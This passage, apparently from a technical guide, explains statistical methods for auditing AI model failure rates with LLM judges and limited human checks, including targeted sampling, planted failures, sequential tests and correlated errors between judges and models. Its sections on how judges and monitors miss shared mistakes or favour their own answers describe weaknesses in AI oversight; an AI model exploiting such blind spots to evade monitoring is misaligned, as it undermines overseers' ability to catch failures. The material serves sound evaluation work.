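An output with four times the expected squared error therefore gets twice the chance of a check. The reason is the same as for Neyman allocation. For adjusted scores, √u is σ. If some outputs are uncertain enough, the best policy is to have people check all of them and to use a different γ for the rest. Angelopoulos and colleagues find the cut-off by trying a range of values.

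Suppose a human check costs $5 and a verdict costs one cent, and the judge in the running case gives adjusted scores of 67% for flagged outputs and 1.2% for passed ones. For a two-point margin, the options are:

| Policy | Flagged outputs checked | Passed outputs checked | Judge verdicts | Human checks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | | | 0 | 864 | $4,320 |
| Same rate for all | 4.0% | 4.0% | 10,100 | 402 | $2,110 |
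| Square-root rule | 9.4% | 2.1% | 8,000 | 249 | $1,325 |

The square-root rule uses 249 human checks, slightly more than the minimum of 234, because using fewer than 249 would require more extra verdicts than the saved checks are worth.

### Savings on real data

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both policies by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena prompts. To reach a typical error of five percentage points, the square-root rule needed about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater would have needed alone. When they kept only the comparisons that were easiest and hardest for the cheap rater, the rule needed about 50%. Both raters were AI models. The expensive one was a majority vote of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash judgments, and the cheap one was a small model trained to predict that vote. Two AI models may agree more closely than a model and a person would.

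They could also set the policy using comparisons between other models, which many audits don't have. Without such data, an auditor needs human checks to find out where human checks are most useful. For this case, Angelopoulos and colleagues had the expensive rater label the first 200 examples, and the savings were smaller. On questions where people had judged whether an answer was correct and supported by its source, the square-root rule was only slightly better than a uniform rate. On images, the two were about equal. On summaries in several languages, the cheap rater was so poor that even a perfect policy would have gained little.

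In the running case, a cold start would raise the total from 249 checks to about 391. This assumes that people check 200 random outputs first and that the analyst averages that result with the later targeted one, giving more weight to the more precise result. The 200 outputs would contain only about two failures that the judge missed, which is a weak basis for deciding how often to check outputs the judge passed.

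Using data from an earlier model avoids most of this burden. It is safer here than in the Rogan–Gladen correction because the old data only affect which outputs people check, and the estimate comes from their new verdicts. If the judge has become worse, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased.

Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2025), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, use an easier way to get uncertainty scores, which is to ask the model for them. In their method, confidence-driven inference, GPT-4o labels a text and then states the probability that its label is right. As human labels come in, a second, small model learns to predict GPT-4o's errors from this stated confidence. The chance that a person checks a text is proportional to the square root of its predicted error.

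They tried this on the politeness of online requests, the stance of headlines on global warming, and the political leaning of news articles, treating human labels as the truth. With GPT-4o's help, 500 human labels gave results as precise as 30% to 319% more human labels would give without it. The largest gain was for measuring how a feature of the wording affects politeness, which is a different problem from estimating a failure rate.

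The estimates most like a failure rate were the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning articles. For these, using confidence-driven inference was equivalent to having 30% and 64% more human labels. Random selection with plain PPI was equivalent to having 21% and 61% more, so targeting added little. Some of the difference may come from tuning the weight on GPT-4o's labels, which only confidence-driven inference did.

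### When targeting backfires

Targeted checking does the most harm when the judge is confidently wrong. Suppose the judge in the running case gives every passed output a 0.01% chance of failure, when the true figure is 1.2%. An auditor who believes these scores will send nearly all the checks to flagged outputs. With the total fixed at 234 checks, the margins are:

| Allocation | Flagged | Passed | Margin |
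|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman, with the true failure rates | 95 | 139 | 2.0 points |
| Random | 32 | 202 | 2.6 points |
| Neyman, with the overconfident scores | 206 | 28 | 3.5 points |
| Half random, half by the overconfident scores | 119 | 115 | 2.0 points |

The auditor may not notice the problem, because there is a 72% chance that the 28 passed outputs people check contain no failures. The estimated failure rate would then typically be 9% plus or minus 0.9 points, which excludes the true rate of 10%. Otherwise, each missed failure that people find raises the estimate by about three points.

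Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found the same effect in survey data. They estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate from a Pew post-election survey, using a model to predict each person's answer. They trained the model on little data so that its uncertainty scores would be poor. Choosing people by those scores gave less precise results than choosing them at random, because a few people whose answers the model predicted badly were very unlikely to be chosen.

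Their remedy is to blend the targeted chances with uniform ones, as in the last row of the table. They estimate the judge's error on each item and choose the blend with the lowest variance, allowing for errors in those estimates. If the estimates are good, the blend is at least as precise in large samples as either targeted or random selection. On the Pew data, it did better than both.

Blending raises the margin only slightly when the judge's scores are right. In the running example, an even mix of the correct Neyman allocation and random checks raises it from 2.0 to 2.1 points. Liu and colleagues' method includes a similar safeguard. They add 0.75 to the estimate of σ in every stratum, and because that estimate can't exceed 0.5, no question is much more than 1.7 times as likely to be selected as any other.

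Random noise in the scores is less dangerous than overconfidence. When Gligorić and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to GPT-4o's stated confidence in the global warming task, the gain stayed between about 40% and 43%. This is probably because their error-predicting model learns from the human labels that noisy scores mean little, and so makes the chances of selection more equal. It can't learn this about outputs that people almost never check. An auditor with no evidence yet about a judge's confident passes should therefore start close to random selection, and move checks towards flagged outputs only as human verdicts show that this is safe.

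## Measuring the judge's error rates and noticing when they change

Every formula for the number of human checks contains K or the judge's two error rates, and nobody knows these when an audit begins. Auditors usually estimate them from a pilot, a small random sample that people check before the auditors decide how large the audit will be.

### The pilot sample

Suppose an auditor estimates from a pilot that K is 0.7 and wants a two-point margin for a model that fails 10% of the time. With unlimited judge verdicts, the auditor plans 0.3 × 864, or 259, checks. If K is really 0.5, they give a margin of 2.6 points, because the margin grows by a factor of √(0.5/0.3). A two-point margin would have taken 432 checks. The estimate is less precise than planned but still unbiased.

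This mistake is easy to make. For a judge that catches 90% of failures, a K of 0.7 means a false-alarm rate of about 2.4%, and a K of 0.5 means about 6.4%. In a pilot of 100 outputs, the judge with the lower rate would produce about two false alarms and the other about six, but the other would still produce two or fewer about 7% of the time.

A pilot of n random checks estimates K for the judge in our running example with a standard error of about 1.5/√n. With 100 checks, the standard error is 0.15, while the true value of K is 0.56. Measuring K to within 0.1 at 95% confidence would take about 860 checks, as many as the whole audit would need without a judge, so a very large pilot has little point. Kim advises planning with a low value of K. Subtracting one standard error (0.15) would raise the budget in our example from 383 checks to about 510.

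It's usually better to treat the pilot as the first part of the audit. If the pilot is a random sample of the outputs being judged, its checks count towards the total. The auditor can then recalculate K partway through and add checks if needed. In the first example, recalculating after 259 checks would show that the audit needs about 173 more.

### Dividing checks between failures and good outputs

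The Rogan–Gladen correction needs the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately, so the auditor also has to decide how many true failures and how many good outputs to use. Lee and colleagues give an adaptive procedure for this:

1. Take about ten true failures and ten good outputs, and run the judge on them.
2. Estimate the two error rates, adding one right and one wrong verdict to each group so that neither rate comes out as zero.
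3. Divide the full budget so that the ratio of failures to good outputs is q/(1 − q) × √[(1 − s)/f], where q is the share of all outputs that the judge flags.
4. Keep at least the pilot number in each group.

Their estimate, mentioned earlier, that about 200 evenly split checks give an interval 0.1 wide looks optimistic. It assumes a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers, rejects 10% of right ones and has passed 30% of the test answers. For that judge, their own formula gives a width of about 0.13 with 200 evenly split checks and 0.11 with the adaptive split. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 takes about 360 checks with the even split and 240 with the adaptive one.

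The example is also unusually easy. The judge passes 30% of all answers and 30% of wrong ones, which implies that almost no answers are right, so cutting the interval off at zero removes its lower half. If the model were right half the time, the same 200 checks would give an interval about 0.18 wide.

For the judge in the running example, the rule would split a budget of 200 checks into 36 failures and 164 good outputs. This is barely more precise than a random sample, which would contain about 20 failures. Finding 36 true failures would also take about 360 random checks here, and an analyst who had made that many should use all of them. The procedure is therefore most useful to a developer who already has a store of outputs with known human verdicts.

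### Why the catch rate is expensive to measure

Only true failures provide information about the catch rate. Measuring a 90% catch rate to within ten points takes 1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.10², or about 35 of them. The number of random checks needed to find 35 failures grows quickly as failures become rarer, while the same checks measure the false-alarm rate more and more precisely:

| True failure rate | Random checks to find 35 failures | Margin on a 5% false-alarm rate |
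|---|---|---|
| 10% | 350 | 2.4 points |
| 1% | 3,500 | 0.7 points |
| 0.1% | 35,000 | 0.2 points |

Checking more of the flagged outputs hardly helps, because nearly all the uncertainty is about how many failures the judge passed. At a 1% failure rate, the best split between flagged and passed outputs still requires about 3,400 checks.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the audit. For estimating a failure rate, a rough catch rate is often good enough. If the true failure rate is 1% and the catch rate is 90%, an analyst who believes the catch rate is 80% gets a Rogan–Gladen estimate of 1.1%. An error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate far more, to 2.2% or −0.2% depending on its direction. But if the judge is a monitor meant to stop dangerous actions, the catch rate is the main thing its users need to know.

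### Planted failures

An auditor can measure the catch rate with fewer human checks by planting failures. The auditor writes bad outputs, or gets a model to produce them on purpose, and mixes them with real outputs. Thirty-five planted failures are enough to measure the catch rate to within ten percentage points, however rare real failures are. The analyst has to leave the planted failures out when estimating the failure rate.

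Using a judge can mean far fewer human checks when auditing for severe failures. Suppose the judge catches all of 17 planted failures, which supports a catch rate of at least 80% with 97.5% confidence. It then scores about 46,000 real outputs, and people check every one it flags and find no severe failure. Together, these results show with 95% confidence that the model fails severely less than once in 10,000 outputs. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, people would check about 46 flagged outputs, compared with about 30,000 outputs in an audit without a judge.

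All of this assumes that the judge catches real failures as often as planted ones. Lee and colleagues warn that a judge's error rates can vary with the length or style of a response or the type of prompt, and planted failures may differ from real ones in each of these ways. Planted failures also include only mistakes that somebody thought of. If the judge catches only 20% of real severe failures, the evidence above supports a limit of about 1 in 2,500 rather than 1 in 10,000.

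Real failures from earlier audits are a better source, as long as people found them by checking outputs at random. A collection built from outputs the judge flagged contains no failures the judge missed, so the same judge would appear to catch 100% of failures.

A few real failures are enough to expose a large difference between the judge's catch rates on planted and real failures. Suppose the judge catches 90% of planted failures. If it also catches 90% of real ones, it has about a 1% chance of catching six or fewer out of ten real failures. If it catches 60% of real ones, that chance is 62%. An auditor who relies on planted failures should therefore keep making some random checks and compare the two catch rates, although for very rare failures there may be no real cases to compare.

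### Intervals from a small number of checks

With few human checks, using a judge can make the estimate of the failure rate less precise. The analyst has to use the same small sample to estimate both the failure rate and how much weight, λ, to give the judge, and a bad estimate of λ adds noise. According to the formulas for double sampling and tuned PPI, a judge never makes the estimate less precise, but those formulas assume large samples.

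Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out exactly how much noise this adds when there are unlimited judge verdicts. If the verdicts and human labels follow a normal distribution, tuned PPI beats people alone only when K is above 1/(n − 2). That is an easy condition to meet, just 0.06 for 20 checks. Pass/fail verdicts with uncommon failures are harder. Mani and colleagues also give a general formula for a version of tuned PPI that splits the human checks in half, estimates λ on one half, applies it to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the results. For the running judge it gives:

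| Human checks | Variance compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 20 | 118% |
| 30 | 93% |
| 50 | 74% |
| 100 | 59% |
| 383 | 48% |
| Large-sample formula | 44% |

With 20 checks, this otherwise good judge makes the estimate worse. With 383, the margin is about 2.1 points instead of the planned 2.0.

Splitting the checks this way, called cross-fitting, keeps the estimate unbiased and makes its interval more reliable. If the analyst uses all the checks for both purposes, the usual variance formula always gives a narrower interval than human checks alone would, even when the true error is larger. Mani and colleagues showed this on protein data, where the predictions had a K of about 0.66. With 20 labels, the unsplit intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than either the cross-fitted intervals or those from human labels alone.

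Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, found the same weakness and pointed out that most earlier studies of PPI had used at least 50 labels, and usually more than 200. Estimating λ is the same problem as fitting a regression line, so they used a standard remedy, ridge regression, which adds a constant to the denominator of λ and so pulls it towards zero. They also tried replacing the straight line with an S-shaped curve, which suits yes/no labels better. On a set of scientific problems, both versions matched or beat using human labels alone.

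Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the data, don't solve the problem. Bowyer and colleagues found that they were also too narrow in small samples. For the running judge, a sensible policy would be to use the human checks alone, with a Wilson interval, when there are fewer than about 50 of them, and cross-fitted PPI when there are more. A weaker judge or rarer failures would raise that threshold.

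### Certified tests with a noisy judge

Some audits only need to establish that the failure rate is below a limit. Feng and colleagues designed a test for this that uses a judge whose error rates come from a small set of human checks. It works as follows:

1. Convert the limit on failures, L, into the flag rate that a model exactly at the limit would produce, which is f + (s − f)L.
2. Lower this flag rate by 1.645 standard errors, for a 5% risk of passing a model at the limit. The standard error includes the uncertainty in s and f as well as the random variation in the judge's flag rate.
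3. Certify the model if the judge's actual flag rate is lower than the result.

In the running case, the model's expected flag rate is 13.5%, while a model at the 15% limit would have a flag rate of 17.75%. To have an 80% chance of certifying the running model, the test needs about 200 human checks and a very large number of verdicts, compared with about 280 checks without a judge. If the auditor knew s and f exactly, about 465 verdicts would be enough, with no human checks. Feng and colleagues call this difference the oracle gap.

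A test based on tuned PPI would do better, needing roughly 125 checks here. PPI also usually beat the noisy-judge test in Feng and colleagues' experiments. They defend their test because it shows users how the judge errs, which helps them choose a judge.

They also describe their guarantee as holding for finite samples, but their theorem limits the risk of passing a bad model only to 5% plus an error term, which shrinks as the numbers of verdicts, checked failures and checked good outputs grow. They acknowledge that the approximation can break down when the calibration set is tiny or failures are rare, and suggest exact binomial bounds for those cases. The planted-failure calculation above uses such bounds, so it needs no large-sample approximation.

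### Stopping as soon as the result is clear

People often look at the results as checks come in and stop when they seem good enough. Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this. Each 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate, but if an auditor looks ten times at equal steps, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 19%. Stopping at the first interval that falls below the limit selects for these errors. *CELEUS* (2026), which develops a sequential method for evaluating language models, makes the same criticism of earlier methods that choose informative test items.

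Stopping when the interval is narrow enough causes a milder version of the problem. A sample in which 8% of outputs have failed so far reaches a margin of two percentage points after 707 checks, while one at 12% needs 1,014. Checking therefore ends sooner when the estimate happens to be low, which leaves fewer further checks to correct it.

The solution is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that have a 95% chance of all containing the true value. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) credits Darling and Robbins with introducing the idea in 1967 and uses it to stop audits of dataset labels early. One way to build such methods is by betting. To test whether the failure rate is below 15%, the auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each good output multiplies the stake by 0.90/0.85, or 1.06, and each failure multiplies it by 0.10/0.15, or 0.67. If the model fails 15% of the time,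 these factors average 1, so the bet is fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore look at the stake after every check and certify the model once it reaches 20.

For a model that fails 10% of the time, this takes about 275 checks on average, close to the 280 of the fixed-size test. For one that fails 5% of the time, it takes about 90. If the true failure rate is 13%, the stake tends to shrink and may never reach 20, so the auditor should still set a maximum number of checks.

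The method saves far fewer labels when the goal is a fixed margin of error, because the interval doesn't narrow much sooner for a good model. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combined judges' verdicts with human labels chosen where the judges were least informative. On Chatbot Arena votes, this approach needed about 870 human labels for an interval 0.10 wide, against about 1,100 for the best competing method. But an ordinary 95% interval of that width needs at most 384 labels without any judge, if the sample size is fixed in advance. When that is possible, a fixed sample is the better choice for measuring a rate, and sequential methods are better kept for decisions. Judges' verdicts can help with those decisions too, since *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) shows how to add predictions to betting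 tests without losing the guarantee.

Bayesian statisticians disagree that stopping early needs an adjustment. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that a Bayesian conclusion depends only on the data and the prior assumptions, so the reason for stopping is irrelevant. That is correct about what to believe given the prior. But a regulator would probably care how often a developer who keeps checking until the result looks good will pass a model exactly at the limit, and the Bayesian argument puts no bound on that. The method also assumes that the items arrive in random order and that the model doesn't change during the evaluation. Inspect, the evaluation software it works with, shuffles items only if the user requests it.

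An auditor has to set the margins and limits beforehand, whichever method they use. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adds that two runs of a sequential test can stop at different points, which makes results harder to reproduce.

### When the model, the judge or the prompts change

Error rates measured in one audit can be wrong by the next. How much of the old human work survives depends on what changed:

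| What changed | What the old human checks still provide | New checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| The judge or its prompt | Its new error rates, after a rerun on the old outputs | Few or none |
| The mix of prompts or response types | Error rates for each type | Those for new types |
| The evaluated model | A starting guess for K and for which outputs to check | A new random sample |
| The definition of a failure | Nothing until people review the outputs again | A full new set |

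A new judge is the easiest case, because the human verdicts on old outputs still apply. The developer can run the new judge on those outputs and compare its verdicts with the human ones. But if the developer uses the same human verdicts to pick the best of several judges, the chosen judge's measured accuracy will be too high. Feng and colleagues recommend choosing the judge on a separate set of checked outputs, or applying a statistical correction if reuse is unavoidable.

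A change in the mix of outputs can distort the estimated failure rate even if the judge performs as before on each type. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 3% on short responses and 13% on long ones, and 80% of good responses are short, which gives the overall 5% rate of the judge in the running example. A new model still fails 10% of the time, but half of its good responses are long. The false-alarm rate rises to 8%, and a correction that uses the old 5% gives an estimated failure rate of 13.2%. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, which would give the right answer here without new labels. This method corrects only for differences that the analyst has thought to measure.

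A new model is the hardest case because it may fail in new ways. The judge's flag rate can give a warning without any human checks, but the warning is ambiguous. With 10,000 verdicts, a rise from 13.5% to 16% is far too large to be chance, but it could mean more failures or more false alarms. A lower flag rate can also accompany more failures. The model with subtler failures described earlier is flagged less often than the running model, although it fails more often.

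A reasonable procedure for re-checking is:

1. Keep a set of outputs with human verdicts that nobody uses for tuning, and rerun the judge on it regularly. Because the outputs stay the same, any change in the verdicts must come from the judge.
2. When a new model arrives, have the judge score its outputs and people check a random 100 of them.
3. Compare the judge's error rates with the old ones, and look at the individual mistakes for new kinds of failure.
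4. Use the new checks to recalculate K, then continue with double sampling until the audit reaches its planned precision.
5. Between releases, spread the random checks over the month instead of doing them all at once, so that they also reveal changes in how people use the model.

Step 3 can detect only large changes. If the false-alarm rate doubles from 5% to 10%, 100 checks will show a statistically significant rise only about 55% of the time. An auditor who finds no significant change should therefore still base the estimate on the new checks instead of going back to the old correction, and use the old checks only for planning.

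A developer deciding whether to keep a model update may need fewer labels. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses betting tests to decide whether accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance. Prompts on which both versions give the same final answer need no label, because they can't change the difference in accuracy. This avoids much of the labelling on benchmarks with short answers, but little of it when the outputs are essays or long agent sessions, which are almost never identical.

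Zhou and colleagues also found that Neyman allocation, the best way to divide a fixed number of checks, can be a poor choice here. It rarely labels prompts on which the judge is confident, so an unexpected label on one of them would carry enormous weight. The auditor has to keep every bet small so that such a label can't wipe out the stake, and evidence builds up slowly even if none appears. In their tests, raising the judge's accuracy from 93.3% to 99.9% increased the number of labels that Neyman allocation required. Their method labels each prompt with a probability at least proportional to how far the result could fall below the judge's prediction, and it needed fewer labels in total than any of the alternatives.

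Old checks can also contribute to the new estimate as limits on the judge's error rates, using the method of Shen and colleagues. Suppose earlier audits suggest that the false-alarm rate is between 3% and 7% and the catch rate is between 80% and 100%. A flag rate of 13.5% then implies a failure rate between 7.0% and 13.6%, before anyone has checked any new outputs. Narrower limits would save more checks but would bias the estimate if the judge's true rates had moved outside them. The limits should therefore be wide enough to cover the changes seen between past versions, but a developer with only one past audit cannot know how wide that is.

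## Mistakes that judges share with the models they check

A judge is most likely to miss a wrong answer when it would have given the same answer itself. If a model repeats a common misconception about a drug and the judge learned the same misconception, the judge will pass the answer. Shared mistakes like this lower the judge's catch rate and therefore K, the squared correlation that determines how many human checks the judge can save.

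If shared mistakes cut the catch rate of the judge in the running example from 90% to 60%, while its false-alarm rate stays at 5%, K falls from 0.56 to 0.29. The minimum number of random checks for a two-point margin then rises from 383 to 614. Choosing outputs by the judge's verdict also helps much less, because more of the failures are now among the outputs it passed. With the best split of checks between flagged and passed outputs, the minimum rises from 234 to 539.

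### How far two sets of mistakes can overlap

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two checkers that judge the same false claims. The share of those claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each checker accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If the checkers' error rates are 10% and 5%, independent errors give an overlap of 0.5%. The overlap can't exceed 5%, which it reaches when the worse checker makes every mistake that the better one makes. The error rates alone therefore leave a tenfold range.

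The same formula applies to a judge and the model it checks when both answer yes/no questions. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of questions, the judge would be wrong on 5%, and the judge flags every answer that differs from its own:

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Raw score | K | Minimum checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 95% | 5.0% | 14.0% | 0.61 | 341 |
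| 0.3 | 2.5% | 75% | 2.8% | 10.1% | 0.52 | 412 |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% | 50% | 0% | 5.0% | 0.47 | 455 |

The judge agrees with people on 95% of answers in every row, so its agreement rate doesn't show how much its mistakes overlap with the model's. Each question the judge gets wrong produces one wrong verdict, which is a miss if the model was also wrong and a false alarm if the model was right. More overlap turns false alarms into misses, so K falls less than the catch rate. For a monitor, though, the fall in the catch rate from 95% to 50% matters more.

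### Evidence from benchmarks

A judge that checks a model's answer against its own misses an error only when both chose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models agree when both are wrong. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. On HELM, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

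Suppose a judge flags any answer that differs from its own, and it is wrong on half of the four-option questions that the model gets wrong. If both chose their wrong answers at random, they would pick the same one a third of the time, and the judge would catch 83% of the model's failures. If they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the judge would catch 70%.

When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, accuracy was the stronger predictor. Agreement was about 5.5 points higher for each standard deviation of accuracy in either model, and about 2 points higher for models from the same company. On Hugging Face, a shared company added nearly 7 points and accuracy only about 1.4. A Google model and one from the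 company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection.

Kim and colleagues then used the best model from each company as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself because it counted shared wrong answers as correct. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. Some judges especially overrated models from their own company. They recommend measuring error rates against true labels for each pair of judge and model, which supports giving every new model its own human checks.

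Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that adjusts for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement accounts for the probability each model gives to every option. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of ten-option questions would agree 64% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their similarity is 0.30.

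Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard. They also had nine models judge written answers without seeing the official solutions. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

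Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier and measured overlap mainly on multiple-choice questions. They are good evidence that those models shared far more mistakes than they would have if their errors were independent, but they can't show what share of mistakes a current judge would catch in a long answer or an agent's session.

### Shared weaknesses or hard questions

Two models can get the same questions wrong because those questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this by reanalysing data from the same two leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. The extra correlation shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

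This doesn't prove that the models were independent, because the method infers difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the method rates the questions in it as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them almost vanished, then returned as they added other companies' models. On Hugging Face, they found clusters of models that matched developers and model families more closely than they matched subjects, which suggests that some of the overlap there was real.

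The number of human checks doesn't depend on why a judge misses failures. A judge that misses 40% of them has the same K whether the cause is its training data or the difficulty of recognising them. The cause does matter for choosing a remedy. If difficulty is the main cause, a second judge of similar ability will miss many of the same failures, so the developer needs a better judge or more human checks on hard questions. If shared training is the main cause, a judge from a different model family could help.

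### Judges that can't solve the task

A more direct test checks whether a judge does worse on problems it can't solve. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers, such as a swapped name or a reversed condition, and asked models to repair them with and without a hint. They then had Gemini 3 Flash compare two attempts by the smaller Qwen3-8B, only one of which had fixed the error. Gemini chose the right attempt 87.7% of the time for errors it could repair without a hint, and 72.2% of the time for errors it needed a hint to repair.

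A stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose correctly in 80.9% of such comparisons between Qwen's attempts. When the attempts came from Gemini 3 Flash, which is much closer to it in ability, it chose correctly in only 54.6%, counting ties as errors. The second set contains problems that Gemini 3 Flash couldn't repair unaided, so harder problems probably explain part of the drop. An AI model decided which attempts had fixed the error, but it had access to the solution, and its verdicts matched human ones well on these planted errors.

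Judges may also go easier on their own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, reports that every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even after adjusting for how convincing each model's errors were. But *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) found no such effect when three models judged answers based on supplied documents. Judges flagged planted errors in their own model's answers only 0.5 points less often than the other judges did, with an interval from 2.7 points less to 1.7 points more. This may be because a judge with the source document can check the answer against the text instead of relying on what it learned in training.

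### Pairing different model families

Developers often choose a judge from a different company, hoping it will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families, from GPT-J, released in 2021, to Gemma 4. The models judged fixed claims from five datasets. To compare families, they used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its written answer.

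With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. That rise came from two models, each the only one in its family and both less accurate than average. Without them, the share was 8.4% for both same-family and cross-family pairs.

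The benefit of changing family is small because about half of the overlap comes from the first term of the formula, the product of the error rates, which the change doesn't reduce. The overlap varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. A developer should therefore measure the overlap for the pair it plans to use, since it is hard to predict from the companies that made the models. The overlap might be larger in practice, because the models in this experiment judged fixed claims instead of each other's answers.

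### What can be certified without human labels

Measuring the overlap in mistakes normally takes human labels, but Gorbett and colleagues show that contradictions can reveal part of it. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both, they share a mistake, whichever claim is true. The fraction of pairs where this happens is a lower bound on shared error.

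Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the bound is 6%. In the other four, at least one model accepts only the false claim. That looks exactly like a correct verdict, so the bound leaves them out.

On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, after correcting for a tendency to say yes. Without labels, the method certified 2% to 11% as false. It works worst on the most consistent judges, because the bound it gives for a judge that never contradicts itself is zero, however many mistakes that judge shares.

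Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without labels, the verdicts of two models can't rule out that every claim both accept is false. The method can therefore show that a pair of judges is unreliable, but not that it is reliable enough to replace human checks. The method also needs claims that have an exact opposite, which an essay or an agent's session doesn't have.

Confidence scores can help people find the remaining shared mistakes. When Gorbett and colleagues ranked jointly accepted claims by the confidence of the less certain probe, 23% of the least confident tenth were false, compared with 10% overall. An auditor could use this ranking to choose outputs for human checks, as long as confident outputs also have a reasonable chance of being checked.

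### Panels of judges

Another common remedy is to have several judges vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information such a panel provides, using a formula from survey sampling:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether one sentence followed from another in 1,000 examples. The majority label from 100 people counted as the correct answer for each example. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

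The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. A panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On a second dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas the rate would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

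Kohli used examples on which people often disagree, which could exaggerate the problem. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on examples where at least 80% of people agreed. It was worth only 2.0 votes on a test of choosing the better of two responses, where it was right 93% of the time. Choosing one judge per company didn't help.

Adding more judges to a panel helps little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth between 2.0 and 2.2 votes on similar tasks. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on numerical estimation questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.59. At that level, 30 estimates from different models would be worth about 1.7 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors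 of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on people. However, unlikely events can raise the correlation because they surprise all forecasters, and the human figures come from different questions.

### What a panel saves in human checks

Two effective votes don't replace two human checks, since an audit treats a human check as the truth. What matters is how much the panel raises K. Suppose every judge has the running judge's error rates, and the analyst uses the share of judges that flag an output as the score in tuned PPI. For a two-point margin with unlimited judged outputs, people need to make this many random checks:

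| Judges | If errors are independent | If errors correlate at 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 383 | 383 |
| 3 | 181 | 277 |
| 9 | 70 | 231 |
| Unlimited | Close to 0 | 205 |

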